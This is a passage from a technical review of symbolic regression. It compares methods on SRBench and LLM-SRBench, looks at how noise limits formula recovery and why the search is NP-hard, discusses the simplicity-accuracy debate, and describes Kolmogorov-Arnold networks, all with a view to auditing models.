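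The same formula can also be written in many ways. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) report in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* that the set of truly different expressions is orders of magnitude smaller than the space that programs normally search. A regulator who limited formulas to 20 nodes would therefore also have to specify the operators and the counting rule.

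### The 2025 benchmark

The 2025 update of SRBench is the broadest test of how methods trade formula size against accuracy. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets. Twelve were ordinary tables with no known formula, such as crime and air pollution data, and had 47 to 31,104 rows. The other twelve came from science and had 6 to 236 rows.

Each method had up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour to train, on a single processor core. The whole experiment would have taken one core almost two years. Some programs stopped well before their hour was up, so the amount of searching differed between methods even though the time limits were the same.

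No method was the best overall, and even some generally weak methods came first on particular datasets. On a sleep apnea dataset, the most accurate method was FFX, which adds up many ready-made terms. Rils-Rols was slightly less accurate but produced a smaller formula. Most methods produced formulas with fewer than 50 nodes. These accuracy results are optimistic because they use the best test score from each method's 30 runs, and a user normally can't pick a run by its test score.

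Aldeia and colleagues compared the formulas found on the scientific datasets with the accepted laws. For almost every problem, no method found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one. The methods found longer formulas that fitted better or shorter ones that fitted worse. Only one method, ITEA, recovered a law exactly, which was Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain pulsating stars and the logarithm of their period.

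The accepted laws do not always fit the data perfectly, because the measurements contain noise. For Hubble's data on the speeds of galaxies, a longer formula with a higher R² often just fits that noise. Aldeia reports that searches found formulas that beat the current hypotheses on two datasets whose true equations are unknown, though specialists still have to judge whether the new formulas make sense.

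This somewhat supports looking near the Pareto front, since good laws tend to combine small size with high accuracy. But wrong formulas, such as the tanh formula for the planets, lie there too. For seven of the twelve scientific datasets, the formula closest to the accepted law had an R² that rounds to 1.00 and at most 29 nodes, but was not the accepted law.

Among the 25 methods, EQL had the best average rank for test accuracy, 7.5, but its formulas were long, placing it 20th for size. The next most accurate method, PS-Tree, came 24th for size. Rils-Rols was the only method in the top ten for both, at 7th for accuracy and 9th for size. Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

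One possible reason is that users have to fix an EQL's depth and the layout of its operations in advance, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *EditSR*. If the layout doesn't suit the data, the network may need many units to approximate a short expression, and the resulting formula may be too long to understand easily. The 25 methods did not include a KAN, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about how KANs would rank.

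### How much accuracy a short formula costs

Chu and colleagues measured the price of very short formulas in 2026. Their method, LEE, uses a neural network to propose a formula, then feeds the formula and the data back into the network to get a better one. They compared it with 19 other methods on SRBench problems, taking the other methods' results from earlier work. The table shows average test R² and size for some of them, on 116 physics equations without noise and 63 tables with no known formula:

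| Method | R², physics | Size | R², tables | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEE | 0.884 | 9.9 | 0.559 | 9.0 |
| DSR | 0.844 | 15 | 0.562 | 10 |
| GP-GOMEA | 0.996 | 35 | 0.738 | 30 |
| GenSR | 0.987 | 23 | 0.842 | 35 |
| Operon | 0.989 | 70 | 0.794 | 66 |
| SBP-GP | 0.994 | 489 | 0.787 | 634 |
| AI Feynman 2 | 0.931 | 124 | 0.211 | 2,240 |

Chu and colleagues describe LEE's formulas as 2 to 10 times simpler than those of the most accurate methods, with an R² that is 0.10 to 0.17 lower. That gap is about right for the physics equations, but on the tables LEE's R² is 0.18 below GP-GOMEA's and 0.28 below GenSR's.

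In the tables, average R² rose from 0.56 for formulas of about 10 nodes to 0.84 for GenSR's formulas of about 35 nodes, but no method with longer formulas did better. Operon's formulas were almost twice as long as GenSR's and less accurate. A long formula may simply result from a poor search, so an auditor should not take its length as evidence that a shorter one would be less accurate.

A benchmark can overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a short formula if the program misses a good one. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* found such a case with the bell curve, where PySR found the best formulas up to size 6 but improved little beyond that. The PySR runs alone would not have shown that a short formula could fit so well. Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, used exhaustive search on 34 SRBench datasets to find the best attainable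 R² at selected sizes. With their results, researchers can separate the accuracy lost by limiting a formula's size from the accuracy lost because a program failed to find the best formula of that size.

### The case that simplicity is often free

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated black boxes on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he compared complex models with overly simple ones, such as linear models, or with decision trees that 1980s computers could not fully optimise.

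The argument starts from the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, include a model in this set if

training error ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. If 2,000 of 100,000 possible decision trees come within θ of the best one, the ratio is 2%.

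Suppose that every model within some distance of an accurate but complicated model is also in the Rashomon set. If simple models are spread densely enough among the complicated ones, at least one of them lies within that distance and is therefore accurate enough too. For example, a high-degree polynomial may have a lower-degree polynomial close by. The simple model can still be worse than the best one, but by at most θ.

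A simple model's extra error matters less when the data are noisy. Suppose its predictions typically miss the true average outcome by 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this raises the mean squared error by only 1%, from 1.00 to 1.01. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same miss doubles the error from 0.01 to 0.02.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise also affects which models analysts choose. Noise makes the measured error vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models do worse on new data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of models is close to the best (a higher Rashomon ratio). *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that analysts would have to simplify even if a complex process had generated the data. The 2023 paper proves directly that noise raises the Rashomon ratio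 in one case, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) with noise added to the inputs.

The argument therefore holds only if there is enough noise to create a large Rashomon set and simple models can approximate the complicated ones. It also shows only that a good simple model exists, and finding the best sparse model can be computationally very hard. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running several standard algorithms first. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. On some of the SRBench tables, the leading methods did have similar accuracy.

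Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On all 52, extra complexity reduced the training error at first, and then the error levelled off while the Rashomon ratio fell. The level of complexity at which this change occurred was often a good choice. This supports the idea that added complexity soon stops helping, at least for decision trees and polynomials.

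Rudin's own experience supports the same conclusion. In a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, which used some records from the 1880s, boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let power engineers spot problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions.

Logistic regression is too rigid for many other problems, and Rudin recommends sparse additive models or optimised decision trees for them. The risk of another arrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which an additive model can represent but a straight line can't. A boosted additive model builds such curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one input and corrects part of the remaining error, and the trees for each input add up to one curve. A readable model can therefore be highly accurate on tabular data, although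 Chang and colleagues found contradictory curves, which show that its explanation may not be the only one.

These models also show how much the dispute depends on the meaning of "simple". Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, as a plotted curve does. But a curve with 50 steps, written as a formula, would need 50 heights and 49 thresholds, so its node count would be very high. GenSR's 35-node formulas would also fit on the card. A nine-node limit will often reduce accuracy a lot, while a one-page limit may hardly reduce it.

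The argument that simpler models needn't be less accurate weakens when the inputs almost completely determine the outcome. With exact measurements from physics, the true formula has zero error, so even a tiny error rules out a shorter approximation. Rudin also excludes image recognition and language from the argument, because their labels contain little noise and very complex neural networks dominate. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so noise can't explain why a simple model fails to recognize it.

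## How noise changes the formula that is found

Noise lets a short formula predict about as well as the true one, because measurement errors hide the difference between them. With enough noise, a wrong formula becomes the best explanation of the data. A better search program would then find the wrong formula more reliably.

### When a constant beats the true formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) calculate how much noise this takes. They assume that a formula generated the data, that each measurement adds normally distributed noise, and that the analyst has only the data and a prior probability for every formula. Under these assumptions, the most probable formula is the one with the shortest description length.

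They compare the true formula with the one that is most probable before anyone sees the data. In their setup, this is a trivial formula with no operations, such as a constant. The true formula has smaller errors, which shortens the description of the data by

(N/2)·ln(1 + ⟨δ²⟩/s²)

Here N is the number of data points, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and ⟨δ²⟩ is the average squared difference between the constant and the true formula. For the best constant, ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true formula's values over the measured range. But the true formula also takes longer to state, by

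Δ + ((k − 1)/2)·ln N

where k is the number of constants in the true formula, compared with one in the trivial formula. Δ is the extra length due to the true formula's operations, and it equals the logarithm of how many times more probable the trivial formula was beforehand. If Δ is 5, the trivial formula was about 150 times more probable.

The true formula loses when the saving no longer covers the cost. If the noise is large compared with δ, ln(1 + ⟨δ²⟩/s²) is close to ⟨δ²⟩/s², and setting the saving equal to the cost gives the threshold

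s ≈ √( ⟨δ²⟩N / (2Δ + (k − 1)·ln N) )

Suppose ⟨δ²⟩ = 1, Δ = 5 and k = 3. With 100 points, the threshold is √(100/19.2), or about 2.3. With 1,000 points, it is √(1,000/23.8), or about 6.5. The table shows how the balance shifts for 100 points:

| Noise s | Nats saved by smaller errors | Extra nats to state the true formula | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 9.6 | True formula |
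| 2 | 11.2 | 9.6 | True formula |
| 3 | 5.3 | 9.6 | Constant |

At a noise level of 3, the constant is about 76 times as probable as the true formula. An analyst could still guess the true formula, but the data would not justify choosing it. The threshold rises without limit as N grows, so enough data will identify the true formula at any finite noise level. Outside knowledge can also raise the threshold. If a physicist's knowledge made the true formula and the constant equally probable before the data were seen, Δ would be zero and the threshold for 100 points would rise from 2.3 to 3.3.

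The threshold is only an upper bound, because some other formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level. The same calculation works for any simpler formula if δ measures its difference from the true one. For example, a formula as simple to state as the constant might typically differ from the true formula by only 0.05. With 100 points, it would beat the true formula once the noise exceeds about 0.11.

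Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested the calculation on two known formulas with two input variables. They used the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that changes one piece of a formula's tree at a time and spends more time on more probable formulas. For one of the two known formulas, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. A dataset counted as a failure if the program found any formula with a shorter description than the true one.

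Failures began at a noise level of about 0.6 and were almost universal above 2. These levels are in the units of that formula's output, so they can't be compared with the 2.3 in the example. Trivial formulas rarely appeared below 2, so the failures below that level came from other wrong formulas. Above about 3, most of the formulas the program visited were trivial or very simple. Both true formulas stopped being identifiable close to the calculated bound, and with larger datasets this happened at higher noise levels.

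The calculation assumes that the program can write the true relationship as a formula. This may not be possible for many real relationships, in which case every candidate formula is wrong to some degree. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that many different formulas have similar description lengths near the threshold, and that this seems to be normal for real data.

### Good predictions from a wrong formula

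An auditor can't detect the threshold from prediction errors alone. In experiments by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, when noise was well below the threshold, the program found the true formula and predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed. Predictions also came close to that limit well above the threshold, because the noise was so large that the choice of formula made little difference. They were clearly worse than they could have been only near the threshold, where the program found the true formula for some datasets but not others.

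In the example with a noise level of 3, the true formula has a typical error of 3 on new measurements. The constant, which uses none of the inputs, has a typical error of √(9 + 1), or about 3.16, which is only 5% larger.

Those 5% can still matter. Suppose an insurer uses the constant to price 100 similar policies. Averaging their costs reduces the noise to 3/√100 = 0.3, but it does not reduce the error in the constant, which may be 1 for every policy.

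Finding the true formula was an advantage when there was little noise. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks with four hidden layers. The networks did as well as possible at high noise levels, but their error stopped improving as the noise fell because they could only approximate the values between data points, which the true formula gives exactly.

### How a search comes to fit the noise

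The threshold limits even an ideal method, and real programs can fail well below it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared PySR with the Bayesian machine scientist on data from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x. They used 10, 100 or 1,000 points and noise levels of 0.05, 0.5, 5 or 50.

Both programs found the line at low noise. At high noise, the Bayesian program sometimes returned a formula that was too simple, but its extra error was very small compared with the noise. PySR returned formulas that were far too complicated, even with many data points, and some of their predictions were far from the true line. When the true formula was a constant, the Bayesian program always returned a constant, while PySR failed every time.

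Guimerà and Sales-Pardo trace the difference partly to how the programs treat fitted constants. Each extra constant adds ½·ln N nats to a formula's description length, where N is the number of data points. A program that scores formulas only by squared error leaves this term out, which amounts to assuming that each extra constant makes a formula √N times more probable. That factor is 10 with 100 points and about 32 with 1,000.

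The comparison is a fair warning about PySR's default settings, but it has limits. It covers only two very simple targets, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo helped develop the Bayesian program, and a PySR user can choose a different formula from the Pareto front.

A penalty on constants may not be enough, because programs usually fit the constants before they compare formulas. A wrong formula can then look good because its constants happen to suit one sample. To make this harder, *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli, 2026) proposes dividing the data into equal parts that cover the inputs differently, fitting the constants separately in each part, and scoring the formula with the averaged constants.

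Suppose the true formula is y = x² and there are two data points, at x = 1 and x = 3. Fitting a·x² to each point separately gives a = 1 both times, so averaging the two values adds no error. Fitting the wrong formula, a·x, gives a = 1 at the first point and a = 3 at the second. Their average, a = 2, gives a total squared error of 10, compared with 3.6 when a single a is fitted to both points.

Billa and colleagues report that this improved recovery on synthetic problems and gave a better balance of accuracy and size on ten real datasets. Repeating the usual fit did not have the same effect. The method makes a wrong formula score worse only if its constants vary between the parts of the data, so it can't rule out a wrong formula that matches the true one over the whole measured range.

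### Recovery on benchmark equations

SRBench's original tests in 2021 used problems with known equations and added noise at levels of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. According to *ParFam*, most of the methods recovered fewer than 30% of the equations within eight hours even without noise. AI Feynman was the only one to do better, and the results got much worse with noise.

Song, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, tested several programs at the same four levels on 120 physics equations. Their own program, IdeaSearchFitter, asks language models to propose formulas and explain them. The table gives the share of equations each program recovered:

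| Noise level | Operon | AI Feynman | PySR | IdeaSearchFitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 53.3% | 48.3% | 82.5% |
| 0.001 | 7.5% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 25.8% | 71.7% |

AI Feynman was better than PySR on noiseless data but almost useless at the highest noise level. A ranking from noiseless tests can therefore mislead someone who works with real measurements.

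IdeaSearchFitter's prompts included the names and units of the variables, which the other programs did not have. Language models have probably seen many of these textbook equations in training, so names and units may be enough for them to recall the answer. This is a legitimate way to find a known law, but success there is weaker evidence of how the program would do on an unknown one. An explicit check for consistent units did not improve recovery, which was 69.2% at the highest noise level.

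The trivial formula can't explain most of these failures. At a noise level of 0.1, the noise is a tenth of the spread of the target, but in the example above a constant wins only when the noise is more than twice the spread. More likely causes are other formulas that closely resemble the true equation, and programs that search badly or fit the noise.

Studies also define noise levels differently. Song and colleagues scale the noise to the target's standard deviation, whereas *ParFam* scales it to the target's root mean square, which also depends on the average. If the target averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a noise level of 0.1 means noise of 0.1 by the first definition and about 1 by the second, which is as large as the variation the formula has to explain.

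In *Beyond Error-Based Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much steeper fall for PySR. They ran each program 12 times on each of 42 formulas from three standard collections. Without noise, PySR recovered about 42% of the formulas on average, and GP-GOMEA, another genetic programming method, recovered about 16%. With noise, both fell to nearly zero. DSR and DSO, which train a neural network by trial and error to write formulas, recovered about 45% and 29% without noise, and their rates declined gradually with noise.

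Sun and colleagues suggest that genetic programming fits the noise because prediction error guides its search. But DSR's search is also guided by prediction error, so that can't be the whole explanation. The scoring may matter too, because a formula counted as recovered only if its constants were exactly right. A program that fits constants to noisy data may return 0.998·x³ where the truth is x³. Sun and colleagues' own program can't make this error, because it builds numbers out of variables and operators instead of fitting constants. It recovered the most formulas at every noise level.

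*ParFam*, by contrast, ranks PySR among the two methods most robust to noise and notes that PySR was the only method compared that had a noise filter. Together these studies give no single figure for PySR's robustness to noise, because the result depends on its settings, the equations, the definition of noise and the rule for counting a recovery.

### Fit and recovery give different answers

Some programs seem almost unaffected by noise. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025) introduce Brush in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*. They designed it for medical scores, and it can put if-then rules inside formulas. On SRBench's known equations, an average of 84.1% of Brush's results had an R² above 0.99 without noise, compared with 83.6% at the highest noise level.

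Those figures measure fit, while the recovery rates for PySR and AI Feynman measure how often the equation was right. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues also report that more than half of Brush's results had an R² above 0.999 at every noise level. A wrong formula can fit just as well, so their suggestion that Brush recovered about half of the equations doesn't follow from these scores. They acknowledge that Brush's if-then rules and extra weights may prevent it from recovering an equation exactly.

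A high R² was also easier to reach than it would be in practice, because the test data had no noise. At a noise level of 0.1, even the true equation explains only about 99% of the variation in noisy measurements. An R² above 0.999 is therefore possible only on noise-free data, which an auditor of a real model doesn't have.

Other programs also fit data closely without recovering the equation. In *ParFam*'s comparison, Operon was among the leading methods for near-perfect fits, but Song and colleagues found that it recovered no equations at noise levels of 0.01 and above. The same gap appears without noise in *ParFam*'s comparison of its own method with an EQL on 96 equations. The EQL had an R² above 0.999 on 75% of them but recovered only 16.7%, while *ParFam*'s method reached that R² on 93.8% and recovered 69.8%.

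One of *ParFam*'s wrong answers shows how close such a fit can be. The target was sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, with data between −1 and 1, and the program returned

0.569x² − 0.742·sin(1.241x² − 2.059) − 1.655

In that range, the two formulas differ by no more than about 0.001. Outside it, at x = 2, the target is −0.69 and the returned formula gives 0.45. Sampling a wider range fixed the problem, but with noisy data an analyst might never notice it.

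A good fit is enough for someone who only wants predictions within the measured range, but an auditor often needs the program to recover the true formula. Nobody can check this on a real model, so the auditor has to rely on the program's record on similar problems with known answers.

Recovery rates contain errors, and noise adds to them. Suppose the true formula is x₁ + 2·x₂, both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 1,000 rows. The fitted coefficients will typically be off by about 0.1/√1,000 ≈ 0.003, so a program might return 1.003·x₁ + 1.998·x₂. SRBench's rule rounds constants to three decimals, which leaves these unchanged, so it rejects the formula even though the form is right. Reducing the typical error to 0.0005 would take about 40,000 rows.

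The rule is much looser for a constant that multiplies the whole formula. If the true formula is 2·x₁·x₂, the rule correctly accepts 2.006·x₁·x₂, but it also accepts 4·x₁·x₂, which doubles every prediction. An auditor of prices or doses could not accept that as a match.

Aldeia suggests testing equivalence with equality saturation, a technique that applies many algebraic rules at once and keeps all the resulting forms of an expression together. This could catch correct formulas that ordinary simplification fails to recognise. It would not help with inexact constants, since no rule of algebra makes 1.003 equal to 1. To handle these, a test has to compare the form separately from the constants and then check whether the constants are within the error that the noise would produce.

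### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks on noisy data

A KAN's edge functions are flexible curves, so they can fit noise in the data along with the underlying pattern. To measure how much this affects the network's predictions, Liu, Chatzi and Lai trained KANs on noisy data from known functions and compared the predictions with the functions' noise-free values.

They varied the standard deviation of the noise over a tenfold range. The squared error grew with the square of the noise, so it rose about a hundredfold across that range. At every noise level, the squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of data points. At the measured rates, offsetting a tenfold increase in noise would take about 100 to 190 times as much data.

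Liu, Chatzi and Lai gave each of these KANs the same structure as the function it had to learn. On a target with five variables and noise of 0.05, the KAN's squared error was typically 123 times smaller than an ordinary network's. The researchers attribute this advantage to the structure they supplied, so a user who has to guess the structure can't count on it.

Each spline needs enough pieces to fit the true curve, but with too many it starts to fit the noise. The best number of interior joints between pieces was about 8 with 400 data points and about 23 with 51,200. Users can choose the number by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. In the experiments, cross-validation was never more than 24% worse than a rule that used the true function's smoothness, which users normally don't know.

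Where a curve has little or no data, a fit without limits on the spline's coefficients can produce huge values without raising the training error. In one case, the unrestricted fit would have used a coefficient of 7,680, although the limits in these experiments were all below 10. The limits took effect in 676 of 1,120 fits of the outer curves. An auditor reading the plot of an edge function therefore needs to see where the data lie, because the curve's most striking feature may be in a region with little or no data.

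These experiments test the network's predictions, not the symbolic readout. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the individual curves stabilize, and noise makes those curves harder to identify as particular functions. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best-fitting parabola differs from a cosine by only about 2% of the cosine's standard deviation. If noise left an error of the same size in a learned curve that should be a cosine, the curve would match neither function under Bagrow and Bongard's strict tolerance of 1%, and both under their loose tolerance of 10%.

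## What happens with more variables and larger networks

Most formulas in symbolic regression tests have fewer than ten variables, but a model that needs an audit may have hundreds or thousands of inputs. With more inputs, a search program has more candidate formulas to consider, and anyone who reads a formula from a trained network has more curves to name. The formula also gets longer. A formula that combines n inputs using two-input operations, such as addition and multiplication, needs at least n variables and n − 1 operators. That means at least 9 symbols for 5 inputs, and at least 1,567 for all the pixels of a 28-by-28 image.

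### How fast the search grows

In *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) estimate how many strings are possible in a search for a formula of 35 symbols. If each symbol can be any of 15 variables or operations, there are 15³⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁴¹. Formulas in the *Feynman Lectures* typically have 16 symbols, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ strings. A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need about 200 years for the shorter formulas and about 5 × 10²⁴ years for the longer ones.

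Every extra variable makes this worse. There are almost ten times as many 35-symbol strings with 16 symbols to choose from as there are with 15, and about 60 million times as many with 25 as with 15.

Many of these strings are invalid or duplicates, and a huge number of candidates doesn't prove that a search is hard. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to order 35 numbers, but a computer can sort them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try every order.

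In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) prove the claim in the title without relying on counting. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a symbolic regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether whole numbers from a given list, each used any number of times, can add up exactly to a target. For example, 6, 9 and 20 can make 44 (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20) but not 43. Virgolin and Pissis make a one-row dataset in which x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y is the target, and they allow only addition. The formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ fits perfectly if y = 44, but no formula fits perfectly if y = 43. A fast method that always found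 the best formula would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

If constants are allowed, a formula could reach any target by adding the right number. Virgolin and Pissis prevent this with a second row in which every input and the target are zero, so adding any constant other than zero causes an error in that row.

This proves that some symbolic regression problems are hard, but not that typical ones are. The datasets in the proof have one or two rows, and the formula must fit them exactly. Real datasets have many rows, and users accept small errors. The number puzzle is also hard only when the numbers have many digits, because a program can solve it for small numbers by listing every total it can reach. The proof does not rule out a program that quickly finds most short physical laws. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) describes a "notable limitation" in the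 first proof and offers another, also about the hardest cases, based on the problem of connecting points in a network using links with the lowest total weight.

Checking a formula is much easier than finding one. The time needed to evaluate a formula on a dataset grows in proportion to the formula's length and the number of rows, so an auditor can quickly confirm that the formula fits as well as its builder reports. But the auditor usually can't confirm that no shorter or more accurate formula exists, because programs can guarantee the best answer only within a small set of formulas.

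### Making the search smaller

*Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a nearly systematic search scales. The program picks a formula's layout at random and then tries every combination of operations in it. It did well on small formulas but could not handle moderately large ones.

Extra variables usually make a search harder, but the right one can make it easier. For example, the formula (x₁x₂² + x₁)/x₂ takes four operations, but with a new variable z = x₁/x₂ it becomes x₁x₂ + z, which takes only two. One program looks for useful variables like z by generating many small expressions and checking how much each one helps an ordinary regression model predict the target.

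Another way is to split the problem into parts that share no variables. AI Feynman uses its neural network to find such splits. Suppose the true function is a² + 3b and the reference point is a = 1 and b = 2, where the output is 7. Changing only a to 3 gives 15, and changing only b to 5 gives 16. If the two effects add up, changing both should give 15 + 16 − 7 = 24, and it does. The program can then look for separate formulas in a and b. For the product a·b, the same calculation gives 9 instead of the correct 15, but a similar test for multiplication succeeds (6 × 5/2 = 15).

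Splitting a formula into parts saves work for the same reason as Cranmer and colleagues' separate modules. If a 35-symbol formula is the sum of two 17-symbol parts, the number of strings to consider falls from 1.5 × 10⁴¹ to about 2 × 10²⁰. But many functions do not split this way. When one does, the program must use the neural network's predictions as data for each part, so the network's errors can affect the formula.

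Checking units also rules out many candidate formulas. Tenachi and colleagues consider formulas for velocity that may contain a starting velocity v₀, a distance x, a time t, addition, division and cosine. Of the 268 expressions with up to five symbols, only 6, such as v₀ + x/t, have the units of a velocity. Their program checks the units as it writes each formula, so it spends no time on inconsistent ones. The same approach could work with dollars or years, but it would exclude few formulas for a risk score whose inputs are mostly counts and yes-or-no answers.

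Language models can narrow the search further by proposing formulas that make scientific sense. In Song and colleagues' program, one language model writes a short rationale and a rough formula, and another turns this into an expression that software can evaluate. The best results go into the prompt for the next round. Song and colleagues switched off the random mutations and crossovers of genetic programming, so every new formula came from a language model. The program regularly recovered more than 70% of the Feynman equations within ten minutes, but it can only find formulas that a language model would propose.

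### Testing language models on unfamiliar equations

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 100 Feynman problems to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and found signs of memorisation. The error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas in a real search it would have fallen gradually. The researchers therefore built a benchmark of 239 problems that a model is unlikely to have seen.

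Of these problems, 111 were made by solving Feynman equations for a different variable. For example, if the original equation gives a force from two masses and a distance, the new task might ask for the distance. Any problem that a language model could solve without seeing the data was removed.

The other 128 problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. In chemistry, for example, a familiar term for the rate of a reaction is −kA, where A is a concentration and k is a constant. An invented one is kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The language model GPT-4o suggested the terms and judged whether the complete equations were new, and two experts checked that they were plausible.

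A program recovers an equation in this benchmark if its formula has the right form once the constants are removed. GPT-4o checks this, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 problems. The test is more lenient than SRBench's because a formula with the wrong constants can still pass. The table shows the best recovery rates at publication.

| Problems | Number | Best recovery rate | Program |
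|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 111 | 31.5% | LLM-SR |
| Invented, chemistry | 36 | 11.1% | LLM-SR |
| Invented, biology | 24 | 25.3% | LLM-SR |
| Invented, physics | 43 | 9.9% | LLM-SR and LaSR |
| Invented, materials science | 25 | 28.1% | LaSR |

In LLM-SR, a language model writes formulas as short computer programs and improves the best ones. LaSR uses a language model to describe what good formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide a search with PySR. Across all 128 invented equations, the best single combination of program and language model recovered between 13% and 14%. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1% as the best result on the invented equations, which is the figure for materials science alone.

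Many of the wrong formulas fitted the data well. On the materials science problems, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini was within 10% of the correct value at every test point for 88.3% of the equations, but it found the right form for only 20.2%. All the programs had larger errors outside the range of the training data, but those that recovered more equations tended to be more accurate there, so finding the right form has practical value.

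Recovery rates on the rearranged equations had improved by 2026. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) reports that its agent, which uses physical knowledge to guide the search, recovered 42.3% of them when it kept the best-fitting of three attempts. PySR, which uses no language model, recovered 37.8% with a long search and many operators, more than LLM-SR's 31.5% and more than the new agent recovered in a single attempt. Shojaee and colleagues had compared only methods that use language models, so their best score was lower than existing software could achieve.

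The invented equations remained much harder to recover. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) presents HarnessSR, which optimises the software around a language model. HarnessSR recovered up to 12.7% of the invented equations, compared with 5.2% for PySR. According to the paper, invented equations are the better test because a rearranged one may still contain clues that the language model saw in training.

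The 2026 comparison used different language models to propose formulas and a different one, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge them, so the 12.7% figure is not evidence that programs got worse after 2025. Under these conditions, LLM-SR recovered about 5% of the invented equations, compared with 13% to 14% in the original paper. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and again found recovery rates below 10%. Its researchers read the logs and found that a judge can also make mistakes, sometimes altering the constants in the correct equation, so they added a safeguard. Most of the models that proposed formulas in these studies were small or open-weight, so the results may understate what the strongest language models can do.

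Some 2026 papers, including *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, count a problem as solved if the formula's predictions are close enough, and they report much higher scores than papers that require the right form. In *L2G-SR* (2026), the program SR-Scientist predicted every test point to within 1% for 21% to 64% of the invented equations, depending on the scientific field. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, where it ran with other language models, it found the right form for only 7% to 9%. An auditor who reads that a program "solves" most of a benchmark needs to know whether that means close predictions or the right form.

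### Searching with a small Kolmogorov-Arnold network

A KAN can guide a search without being large. *KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) first tries a list of simple formulas, such as a constant times x₁x₂. If none fits, it trains one-layer KANs, in which each unit adds or multiplies one learned curve per variable. A program then matches the curves to named functions. If the result isn't accurate enough, the method splits the problem with AI Feynman's tests or transforms the target, for example by taking its logarithm, and tries again.

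The test used SRSD-Feynman, a version of the Feynman problems with more realistic data, in which a variable may span many orders of magnitude. A second version adds irrelevant variables. The table gives the share of equations recovered.

| Problems | KAN-SR | PySR | KAN-SR, irrelevant variables added | PySR, irrelevant variables added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 20.0% |
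| Medium | 60.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| Hard | 12.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Irrelevant variables barely affected KAN-SR but cut PySR's recovery rate by at least two thirds in every group. This is encouraging for anyone who has to find a few important inputs among many. The comparison may favour KAN-SR, however, because Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez took PySR's results from an earlier study and tuned KAN-SR's complexity penalties during their experiments. Noise was a problem for KAN-SR, which recovered 53.3% of the easy equations, 25.0% of the medium ones and 4.0% of the hard ones at a noise level of 0.1.

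These results come from very small networks. The program has an optional last step that trains deeper KANs, but Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez switched it off because the formulas it finds might be harder to interpret. They write that larger and deeper KANs can represent more functions but become "diffuse", which makes it difficult to extract a formula. Their method works well on problems that break down into small pieces, but often fails on other problems.

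They also applied it to a simulated fermentation, in which microbes consume a substrate and grow. The true growth rate was

30.87·X·S / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4))

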